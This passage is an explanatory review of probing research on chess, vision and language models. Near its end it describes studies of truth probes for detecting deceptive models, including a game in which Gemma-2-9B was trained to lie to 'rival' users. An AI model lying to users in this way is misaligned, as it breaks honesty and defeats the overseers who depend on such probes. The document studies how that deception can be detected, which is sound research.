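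Without search, Leela fails to play the winning move in every forgotten puzzle, although in many of them it can calculate the win. Finding look-ahead with a probe is therefore not enough to predict that Leela will play the winning move, and its failure to play that move does not show that it couldn't calculate the win. The internal computation is evidence that the network might succeed under other conditions, which need to be tested separately. One such condition is having the search switched on. With enough search, the full program solves most of the forgotten puzzles, although it needs more than it would if it took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

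## Depth and shape in image models trained without them

The rules of chess and Othello supply an exact label for every square, but a photograph alone doesn't determine how far away anything in it is. A large object in the distance can produce the same image as a small one nearby. Even the best possible depth probe would therefore get some distances wrong. Photographs do contain many clues to distance, such as the familiar sizes of things, so even a simple baseline may score well. Researchers usually get the true distances from a depth sensor that recorded the scene alongside the camera.

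### Four training objectives

Most networks that researchers have probed for depth are vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares called patches, often 16×16 pixels, and compute an activation for each patch at every layer. The networks differ mainly in their training objectives.

DINO learns to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image. The target comes from a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's weights. DINO's successor, DINOv2, was trained on 142 million images and also learns to match the second copy's activations for patches hidden from the first. MAE (masked autoencoder) learns to reconstruct the missing pixels of an image with about three quarters of its patches removed. CLIP learns to match images to their captions. Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, learns to remove noise added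 to captioned images.

None of these objectives rewards estimating distance, but depth could still be useful for some of them. For example, a network can fill in a hidden patch better if it represents which surface continues behind which. It is harder to see why matching two crops would require depth.

The first sign that such training produces more than its objective requires came from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron and colleagues, 2021), which found that the attention in DINO's last layer traces the shapes of objects. Caron and colleagues compared the most strongly attended patches with hand-drawn outlines. The overlap (shared area divided by total area) was 45.9%, versus 27.3% for the same architecture trained to classify images and 22.0% for an untrained one. They trained no probe, so the outlines can't have come from one. But a network can separate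 a dog from the grass without any information about which is closer.

### Depth and surface direction

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, froze 26 trained networks and probed each one for the depth at every pixel and the direction the surface faces there. They used indoor scenes from NYUv2, which were recorded with a Kinect depth camera, and images from NAVI, which shows about three dozen objects in many poses and settings.

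Their probe is not linear. It takes activations from several layers, combines neighbouring patches and applies non-linear functions, because the researchers saw no reason to expect a network to encode distance linearly or in a single layer. A depth estimate $\hat{d}$ counts as correct if

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat{d}}{d}, \frac{d}{\hat{d}}\right) < 1.25$$

where $d$ is the true depth. For a wall 2 metres away, any estimate between 1.6 and 2.5 metres is correct. An estimate of surface direction is correct if it is within 11.25 degrees. The scores are percentages of pixels:

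| Network | Training objective | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Direction, rooms | Direction, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Matching crops and hidden patches | 93 | 69 | 62 | 48 |
| DeiT III | Classifying images | 87 | 60 | 40 | 27 |
| Stable Diffusion | Removing noise | 83 | 52 | 58 | 40 |
| DINO | Matching crops | 80 | 57 | 49 | 40 |
| MiDaS | Estimating depth | 79 | 59 | 50 | 40 |
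| MAE | Reconstructing hidden patches | 68 | 36 | 45 | 30 |
| CLIP | Matching captions | 52 | 25 | 29 | 17 |

DINOv2 leads in every column. El Banani and colleagues call the success of this kind of training surprising because they, too, see no clear reason why it would encourage a network to encode depth. The training images may explain part of the lead. DINOv2's developers selected them using several existing datasets as a guide, including NYUv2. They used no depth labels, but DINOv2 probably trained on many pictures that resembled the test rooms. It also leads on NAVI's objects, so that resemblance is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

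Probe scores do not rank the complete models by what they can do. MiDaS is a depth estimator, yet its activations score below those of DINOv2 and even DeiT III on rooms. The researchers had replaced its final stage with their probe, and the activations may suit the original stage better.

A network trained on captions can learn something about depth, despite CLIP's poor result. When probed on rooms, a CLIP model built on a convolutional network scored 78%, while a CLIP transformer trained on the same collection of images scored 52%. The architecture evidently matters as well as the objective, but none of the explanations the researchers tested accounts for the whole gap.

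### Rules of thumb as a floor

The probe's maps from CLIP's and MAE's activations are blurry. El Banani and colleagues think these activations capture only rough rules, such as "floor pixels are close" for depth and "floor pixels point up" for direction. Such rules work fairly well in rooms, where the floor is usually at the bottom of the picture, but badly for objects photographed in many poses. CLIP's maps of objects are clearly wrong.

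These rules would make a natural baseline for depth probes. A researcher could predict each pixel's depth from its position alone, using the average depth at that position in the training images. The study reports neither this baseline nor a result for an untrained network. As a rough substitute, suppose that the rules alone would match CLIP's scores. DINOv2 then closes 86% of the gap between the baseline and the maximum score for rooms and 58% for objects, assuming the maximum is 100%. With MAE's score as the baseline, the share for rooms is about 80%. DINOv2's activations seem to contain much more than the rules, but the exact share depends on the true baseline.

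Kim, Samplawski and Marlin (2026), in *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers*, did measure one. They studied DETR, a network trained to name the objects in an image and draw a rectangle around each. DETR computes one activation per object, and they probed it for the object's distance. For comparison, they trained the same probes on nothing but the position and size of the rectangle. A correct estimate is again one within a factor of 1.25:

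| Images | Probe | Rectangle only | Full activation | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic driving scenes | Linear | 44.7% | 93.1% | 88% |
| Synthetic driving scenes | Non-linear | 95.8% | 98.8% | 72% |
| Indoor scenes | Linear | 41.7% | 57.2% | 27% |
| Indoor scenes | Non-linear | 51.8% | 65.5% | 28% |

The driving test includes only cars, which are all roughly the same size, so a car that appears half as tall is about twice as far away. A linear probe can't compute this inverse relation, but a small non-linear one can, which is why the score from the rectangle alone rises from 44.7% to 95.8%. The linear probe on the full activation scores only 93.1%, so its result is no evidence that DETR encodes anything about distance beyond the rectangle. The non-linear probe provides better evidence, since its average error falls from 1.02 metres with the rectangle to 0.54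 metres with the full activation.

Indoor objects vary more in size, so the rectangle alone predicts their depth less well, and the activation makes up about 28% of the shortfall. That figure may be too high, because DETR also outputs the object's category, and someone who knows that a rectangle contains a chair can estimate the chair's real size and, from that, its depth. The baseline should therefore include the category as well as the rectangle.

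### Weak and strong probes

The probe's power affects the verdict on the network too. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, applied three probes of increasing power to the same activations. The first is linear and handles each patch separately. The second also handles each patch separately but is non-linear. The third combines patches and layers, much like the probe of El Banani and colleagues. The scores are for depth in NYUv2's rooms, using large versions of the networks:

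| Network | Linear | Non-linear, one patch | Non-linear, many patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| iBOT-L | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| MAE-L | 0.603 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

iBOT is an earlier network that combines DINO's objective with the prediction of hidden patches. The three networks rank in the same order with every probe. MAE does worse with the strongest probe than DINOv2 does with the weakest, so the limits of a linear probe don't fully explain MAE's low score.

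Zhou and colleagues use the gains to infer how each model encodes depth. If a non-linear probe on one patch does better than a linear one, they take this to mean that the patch encodes depth non-linearly. If combining patches helps further, they infer that the network has spread the information across the image. MAE improves most at both steps, so they conclude that its training disperses depth information, while DINOv2's training makes it linearly readable.

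This interpretation has two problems. A probe that combines patches can work out depth from context by itself, as any trained depth estimator does, so its gain need not come from information that the network had dispersed. The comparison also depends on whether improvement is measured in points or as a share of errors removed. Between the weakest and the strongest probe, MAE gained 9.9 points and DINOv2 only 3.3. But DINOv2 made few errors with the weakest probe, and the strongest removed 39% of them, compared with 25% of MAE's.

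Zhou and colleagues also looked for the directions in activation space that the linear probes rely on. For MAE, 32 directions kept over 98% of the linear probe's score, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. When they removed the main directions, the probe's predictions collapsed. This shows which directions that probe uses, but another probe might find depth in what remains. Singh and colleagues ran a stricter test in their Othello study by training a new probe after the removal. Zhou and colleagues also didn't let the edited activations continue through the network, so their experiment gives no evidence about whether the network uses depth.

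### Angles of hands and heads

A depth map has a number for every pixel, but some physical measurements are a single number for the whole image. Shkolnikov (2026) probed 14 networks for several of these, including how far a hand's fingers are bent, which way a head is turned and the camera's focal length. The main probe is linear and takes the average activation over all patches as input.

For the fingers, the best probes were off by about 6.1 degrees, with an R-squared near 0.55. CLIP scored 0.551 and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, scored 0.556, although a CLIP network of the same size had scored only 52% for depth in rooms. Either CLIP encodes some kinds of shape and not others, or its activations contain more about the whole image than about individual patches. Either way, a single test of depth is not enough to judge what a network encodes about space.

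The choice of probe could also reverse a ranking. With the linear probe, DINOv3 scored higher than DINOv2 on head direction, 0.607 to 0.532. Shkolnikov then trained a probe that learns which patches to weight most heavily, and DINOv2 moved ahead, 0.892 to 0.838. The linear probe had averaged the patches, which mixed the face with the background. With that probe, the sideways tilt of the head was almost undetectable in DINOv2, at 0.052, but the score rose to 0.779 with the new one. The new probe's scores are probably somewhat too high because Shkolnikov also used the test images to decide when to stop training it, and they come from only four people.

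Some of the networks can also answer questions in words, but their answers were much less accurate than the probes. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text, was off by 20.0 degrees when given three examples in its prompt, while a probe on its activations was off by 7.3. The model's error was therefore 2.7 times the probe's. The headline figure of 3.3 compares the model's answers with a probe on a different network. Even the 2.7 figure overstates how much information in the activations is missing from the answers. Judging by the spread of the angles, always guessing each finger's average would give an error of roughly 10 degrees. The model did worse than that, so much of the gap reflects basic facts about the dataset that the probe learned from 6,400 labelled images. When Shkolnikov trained the model further on 2,000 images, the error of its written answers fell to 7.5 degrees.

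### The same point from another viewpoint

If a network represents a scene in three dimensions, its activations for the corner of a table should be similar wherever the camera is. El Banani and colleagues tested this without training a probe. They took two pictures of the same object, matched each patch in one to the patch with the most similar activation in the other, and counted how many of the clearest matches were correct.

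When the viewpoints differed by less than 30 degrees, DINOv2 matched 91% of points correctly and Stable Diffusion did equally well. Between 90 and 120 degrees, DINOv2 fell to 32% and Stable Diffusion to 11%. Large changes are harder for any method because less of the surface is visible in both pictures, but Stable Diffusion fell much further than DINOv2. Its errors were also systematic. In pictures of chairs, it confused one leg with another and one corner of the seat with another, as if its activations encoded "chair leg on the right of the picture" rather than a particular leg of the chair.

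A network can therefore encode the depth of a scene from one viewpoint without having a stable model of the scene. *DINOCULAR* (Almukhamedov, Azirar and Blum, 2026) summarizes later work as showing that consistency between views appears only after further training on multiple views. The paper's own network receives depth as part of its input and trains on matched views, but it still matches only 25% of points at the largest change of viewpoint.

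### Camera motion and a trained adapter

In *SeeSE3*, Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) looked for the movement of the camera, which isn't visible in any single image. They took pairs of frames from videos of motionless rooms and subtracted the first frame's activation from the second's. They then used a linear probe to predict the camera's change of position and its rotation, three numbers each, from this difference. R-squared was −0.28 for DINOv2, worse than always guessing the average movement, and no network did better than 0.09.

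They then trained an adapter, a small network with two layers that transforms each activation before the subtraction:

$$\Delta P \approx W\big(\varphi(z_2) - \varphi(z_1)\big)$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the activations for the two frames, $\varphi$ is the adapter, $W$ is a linear map and $\Delta P$ is the movement. With the adapter, R-squared for DINOv2 reached about 0.65, averaged over three rooms.

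The adapter has about 50,000 adjustable weights and learned from labelled camera movements, so it could have learned the geometry itself instead of reading it from DINOv2's activations. Two controls suggest that the geometry did not come entirely from the adapter. R-squared was strongly negative with raw pixels in place of activations, and −0.12 with a randomly weighted DINOv2. The researchers also compared frames without training anything. For each frame, they found the ten others with the most similar activations and the ten with the closest camera positions and angles. The two lists overlapped by 37% for DINOv2 and by 11% for the random network.

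This overlap comes from DINOv2 alone, but it shows only that nearby views have similar activations. The more detailed result depends on both DINOv2 and the adapter. DINOv2's training arranged the information so that a small network could learn camera motion from limited footage, and that network learned from the labels how to extract it.

The result is also fragile. The three rooms were favourable. Across 707 rooms, each with its own adapter, R-squared for DINOv2 was above zero in 31% and above 0.3 in only 3%. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the failures to short or poor recordings. When they trained adapters on 200 rooms and tested them on 31 new ones, they got a positive score in about half. Four networks that they trained from scratch in exactly the same way had scores ranging from 0.08 to 0.35.

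The distance a camera moves is harder to recover than its rotation, partly because of the images themselves. Turning a camera shifts every point by an amount that doesn't depend on the point's depth, but moving the camera sideways shifts near points more than far ones. A short movement in a small room can therefore look the same as a long movement in a large one. Across thousands of adapter designs, R-squared was positive for rotation in 88% and for distance moved in only 27%.

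Chen and colleagues present their results as an answer to Henri Poincaré, who argued that a motionless observer could never acquire the concept of space. They conclude that such an observer can discover space, up to a transformation that a simple adapter can undo. But the adapter learned it from recorded camera positions, which a motionless observer would not have.

### Changing the depth in a generated image

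These experiments do not show whether the networks use depth. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, addressed this for Stable Diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it over many steps to produce a picture. No sensor can measure the depth of an invented scene, so they ran MiDaS on the finished pictures and used its estimates as labels. Linear probes could predict these depth maps from activations in early steps, when a person could not yet easily make out the scene in the noisy image.

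The researchers then kept the prompt and the starting noise the same, changed the depth map, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the new map. The depth of the scene in the finished picture shifted towards the new map. This is evidence that the network uses the depth information the probe found to lay out the scene.

The evidence is less conclusive than in Othello, where the rules determine exactly which moves are legal on an edited board. The team used MiDaS both to label the training data and to measure the effect of the edits. Depth is also closely tied to the outline of the main object, which linear probes could find in the same activations. An edit meant to change depth may also have moved the outline, which may in turn have changed the depth.

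### Testing for surprise

Developmental psychologists study what infants know about physics by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and measuring whether they look longer. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) adapted this method to V-JEPA, a network trained to predict the activations for hidden parts of a video.

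V-JEPA received the start of a video and predicted the activations for what came next. Its surprise was measured as the distance between that prediction and the activations for the actual frames. Each test pairs a possible event with an impossible one, and V-JEPA passes if its surprise is greater for the impossible event, so guessing scores 50%. It passed 98% of the tests in IntPhys, a set of synthetic videos about objects that disappear, change shape or jump from place to place. On two other collections, GRASP and InfLevel-lab, it scored only 66% and 62%. It had particular trouble with interactions between objects, such as collisions.

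The test needs no probe, so it avoids the question the adapter raised. Nobody trained a predictor on labels for "possible" and "impossible", so the expectations must come from V-JEPA's own training. The surprise comes from a prediction that V-JEPA makes in the way it was trained to, so the network uses the information, which is not just decodable.

However, the test can only detect knowledge that affects the prediction, and it doesn't show where in the network that knowledge is or what form it takes. V-JEPA might represent a hidden toy as an object that still exists, or it might only have learned that things that pass behind a screen usually come out again. Either would make the toy's disappearance surprising. A probe for the toy's position while it is hidden could help distinguish the two, if it were much more accurate than a prediction from the toy's last visible position and speed.

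## Truth directions in language models

V-JEPA learned from videos of the real world, where impossible events hardly ever happen. Language models learn from text that mixes facts with errors, myths, fiction and lies, and they are trained to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. So it is not obvious why they would represent truth at all. The most likely next word can even make a sentence false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives the example "The city of Paris is not in", after which the largest Llama-2 model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country.

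One possible reason, as in the example of the two coins, is that some writers are more reliable than others, and a model predicts text better if it can infer which kind of writer produced it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a similar argument by Joshi and colleagues, who proposed that models group truthful and untruthful writers into personas. Knowing the truth can also help a model predict falsehoods. After a list of yes-or-no questions with wrong answers, the next answer will probably be wrong too, and a model can predict it by working out the right answer and reversing it. But representing what different groups of people believe also improves prediction, so a signal that looks like truth may instead represent what some group believes.

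### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in a model's activations without labels. Such a method could in principle work on questions that no person can answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies only on the logical rule that if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong.

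The researchers write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activation for both texts. From every "Yes" activation they subtract the average "Yes" activation, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of

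$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The squared difference is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The other term is small when at least one of them is near zero, which prevents the probe from always answering 0.5. The probe's final probability of "yes" is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. For the question "Are cats mammals?", four possible outputs give these losses:

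| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The top and bottom rows have the same loss but opposite answers. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the one with the higher score, though they also describe a way to identify the true group without labels.

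"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels, on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. These averages leave out one model that had trained on most of the datasets. CCS beat the model's own answers by almost 13 points on T5 but did two points worse on RoBERTa.

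Burns and colleagues came closer to the original aim in a test with misleading prompts, where they put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. Most models' answers hardly changed, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations therefore still contained information about the right answers even when it gave more wrong ones.

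### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss without tracking what the model knows. The probe can instead track any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it has more than ten words. For example, a probe could output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for long questions, and the reverse for short ones. Its output flips between "Yes" and "No" as the loss requires, so both terms are zero, but the probe has learned only the length of the question.

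The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of their prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the prompts by which word had been added.

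Real datasets seldom contain anything so artificial, so the researchers also inserted an opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, the prompt explained that Alice always misclassifies companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes misclassified companies as she would but classified other topics correctly, although all the probes differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers caution that these probes may not represent Alice's views. For example, when the prompt states her opinion, a probe could predict it by checking whether the word she used matches the proposed answer.

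Logical consistency also seems to contribute little to CCS's success. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with a method that ignores consistency and takes the direction along which the contrast pairs differ most. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) gives an explanation: subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", and CCS then finds the next most prominent one. On many datasets, this happens to be the difference between correct and incorrect answers.

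Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) similarly argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that even if language models have beliefs, CCS is unlikely to find them, because consistency alone cannot identify truth. They tested both CCS and a non-linear probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained with labels. According to *still no lie detector for llms*, their short account of the work, both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, for instance, failed on statements containing "not".

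### The difference between two averages

Marks and Tegmark went back to using labels but chose much simpler statements, whose truth or falsehood their models had very probably learned. Typical examples are "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also used negated versions and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or".

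To decide where to probe, Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* used an experiment on Llama-2. They gave the model a false statement, such as that Chicago is in Canada, and asked it to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced individual activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The label changed strongly when they replaced activations at the name of the city, the end of the statement (including its full stop) or the end of the prompt. They used the activations from the end of the statement for probing.

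Their simplest probe uses the difference between two averages,

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

where $\mu^+$ is the average activation over true statements and $\mu^-$ the average over false ones. A new statement counts as true if its activation, after centring, has a positive weighted sum with weights $\theta$.

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, can find a direction different from the one that represents truth. Suppose an activation has two entries, $(t + f,\ f)$, where $t$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $f$ is an unrelated feature that is equally often +0.5 and −0.5. The average activations for true and false statements are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference points along (1, 0), the direction of truth. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels $f$ and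 leaves the widest gap between the groups. This direction works well for classifying statements, but moving an activation along it to turn a falsehood into a truth also changes $f$.

Probes of both kinds transferred well in the two larger models (13 and 70 billion parameters). After training only on number comparisons that used "larger" and "smaller", every type of probe classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. Training on statements together with their opposites generally helped.

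Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes merely detect likely text. They trained control probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next word or the 100th most likely. The control probes did well on Spanish statements without negation, where truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the largest model assigns. They did worse than chance on datasets where this correlation is negative, such as the negated Spanish statements, where it is −0.89. The truth probes must therefore use something besides likelihood.

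The researchers then used the directions to intervene on the model's activations. They showed the model two labelled examples followed by a Spanish statement. At the end of the statement, they added the truth direction to the activations if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They measured how much this changed the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Suppose this difference averages −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, and the intervention raises it to +0.42 for the false ones. The effect is (0.42 + 0.6) / 1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labels the false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

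| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
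| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In the smaller model, the difference of means worked far better than logistic regression, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. More troublingly, the difference of means still reached 0.70 when its training data was likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements. Truth and probability nearly coincide in the plain Spanish statements used for this test, so the interventions alone are weak evidence that the direction represents truth, and the transfer to negated statements is better evidence.

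### How much the wording explains

The transfer results also hold up against a baseline that Garg calculated from the letter patterns and word sequences in each statement. Within most single datasets, a predictor trained on the wording does no better than chance. The exceptions are the two sets of number comparisons, where it scores 0.97 to 0.99, since a statement that ninety-something is larger than another number below a hundred is probably true. A truth probe that is both trained and tested on these sets therefore shows almost nothing about the model.

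Garg trained the wording predictor on the number comparisons and tested it on the Spanish statements, where it scored 0.49. The published probes scored 0.97, which closes 94% of the gap between 0.49 and a perfect score of 1. With training on cities and testing on negated Spanish statements, the wording predictor scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99. Phrases about numbers or cities don't help to judge a translation, so the probes must rely on something that the model's activations for these subjects have in common.

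In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added an untrained network as a control. For statements about animals, their four types of probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 with the same architecture and random weights, so the signal comes from training. But none of these comparisons shows that the common element is truth, and later studies have found several conditions under which that element changes or disappears.

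### Negated statements

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on other plain statements. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers did not have this problem.

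The early probes had clearly found something, since an AUROC of zero requires as much information as an AUROC of one. A likely candidate is association. Paris and France belong together, which makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. A probe trained only on statements without negation can't distinguish association from truth, so its scores are reversed on negated statements.

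Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described this structure in 2024. They found a general direction that separates true from false in every statement, and a polarity-dependent direction that reverses for negated statements. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explains about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explains about a third. In later layers, the general direction explains more than the polarity-dependent one. The two-dimensional structure therefore seems to be an intermediate stage in the computation, and someone studying a single layer could have mistaken it for the final result.

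Bao and colleagues found that transfer to negation also depends on the model. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Probes on Llama-2-7B did no better than chance on any topic. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B beat chance on four topics, and probes on the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version beat it on all six. They concluded that only capable models represent truth consistently. But beating chance is a low standard, and some of the failures may reflect the choice of layer, since they probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, near where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced.

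### Harder questions and unfamiliar wording

A direction that works for simple facts may not work when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The information was therefore available for the longer lists, but along a different direction. Two-city lists may not require counting, since the model can check each city separately. In arithmetic, probes worked well for sums with one operation and badly for those with two or three.

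The prompt can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the resulting truth direction was almost at right angles to the original one. Findings like these fit the hypothesis that models have a range of truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* attributes this hypothesis to Ying and colleagues.

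In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (October 2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested how probes perform when a statement keeps its meaning but takes an unusual form. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a lower score could not come from a probe's failure to transfer. They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probability to the words.

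On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less familiar. Scores also fell across ten models and four datasets, though by very different amounts. Probes on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters hardly got worse, while those on a Llama model with 70 billion declined the most.

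Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to wording seen in training. But some of the decline in probe scores may occur because the altered text no longer determines the answer, since a typo can turn one name into another and machine translation makes mistakes. That would lower the best possible score, and the study did not measure how well a careful reader would do. Unfamiliar wording also can't explain the whole decline, because translation lowered the scores considerably without measurably raising perplexity. Still, the models' own true-or-false answers also got worse, which suggests that the problem is not confined to the probing method.

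Their non-linear probes trained on negated statements did as well as those trained on the originals, so the earlier failures came from transferring a probe, not from missing information. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a change of text collection broke truth probes, but a change of register, such as from formal to casual language, mostly did not.

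### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Researchers hope to use truth probes to catch models that deceive. They usually train the probe on honest conversations and apply it to suspicious ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a below-chance score on the suspicious conversations does not necessarily mean that the model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it.

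Jayabahu's demonstration is a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite.

| User | Secret bit (truth) | Prescribed answer | Do the labels agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

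The labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are identical on the ally rows, so training on those rows alone produces the same probe whichever one the researcher wants to find. On the rival rows the labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth must have 0.9 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The same ambiguity arises with plain statements about cities, for which truth and association always agree.

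Including rival examples in a probe's training data fixes its failure on rivals. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it lied to every rival in the test. At the last layer, a probe trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, while one trained on both had 1.000. The truth was therefore still available in the model's activations when it lied. The model answered with letters whose meaning changed every round, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a fixed output symbol.

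The mixed probe had about twice as many examples, so the difference between the scores doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may only have detected a copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore tried prompts in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In another version of Gemma, which followed instructions to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This counts against simple copying, but that model lied on only some of the rival trials.

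Not every probe trained on allies tracks the prescribed answer. In one trained model that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, such a probe still had an AUROC of 0.969 for the truth. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfect on allies but disagreed about rivals. The probe trained with the current prompt scored 0.080 on rivals, while one carried over from a different prompt scored 0.986 on the same trials. Accuracy on honest examples therefore doesn't show whether a probe tracks the truth or the prescribed answer.

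### Four things a truth direction might track

A truth direction might track what is true, what the model believes, what people commonly say, or the answer that the situation calls for. In simple statements about cities these nearly always agree. To tell any two apart, a researcher has to test the probe on cases where they differ:

| Possible readings | Test case | What each reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
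| Truth or the model's belief | A falsehood that the model consistently accepts | Truth: low score. Belief: high score. |
| Truth or common opinion | A popular misconception | Truth: low score. Common opinion: high score. |
| Truth or the expected answer | A prompt that calls for a false answer | Truth: the score follows the facts. Expected answer: it follows the prompt. |
| Belief or common opinion | A misconception that the model reliably rejects | Belief: low score. Common opinion: high score. |
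| Belief or the expected answer | A model that conceals a belief researchers have verified | Belief: the score follows the hidden belief. Expected answer: it follows the reply. |
| Common opinion or the expected answer | A prompt that calls for an unpopular answer | Common opinion: the popular claim scores higher. Expected answer: the requested claim does. |

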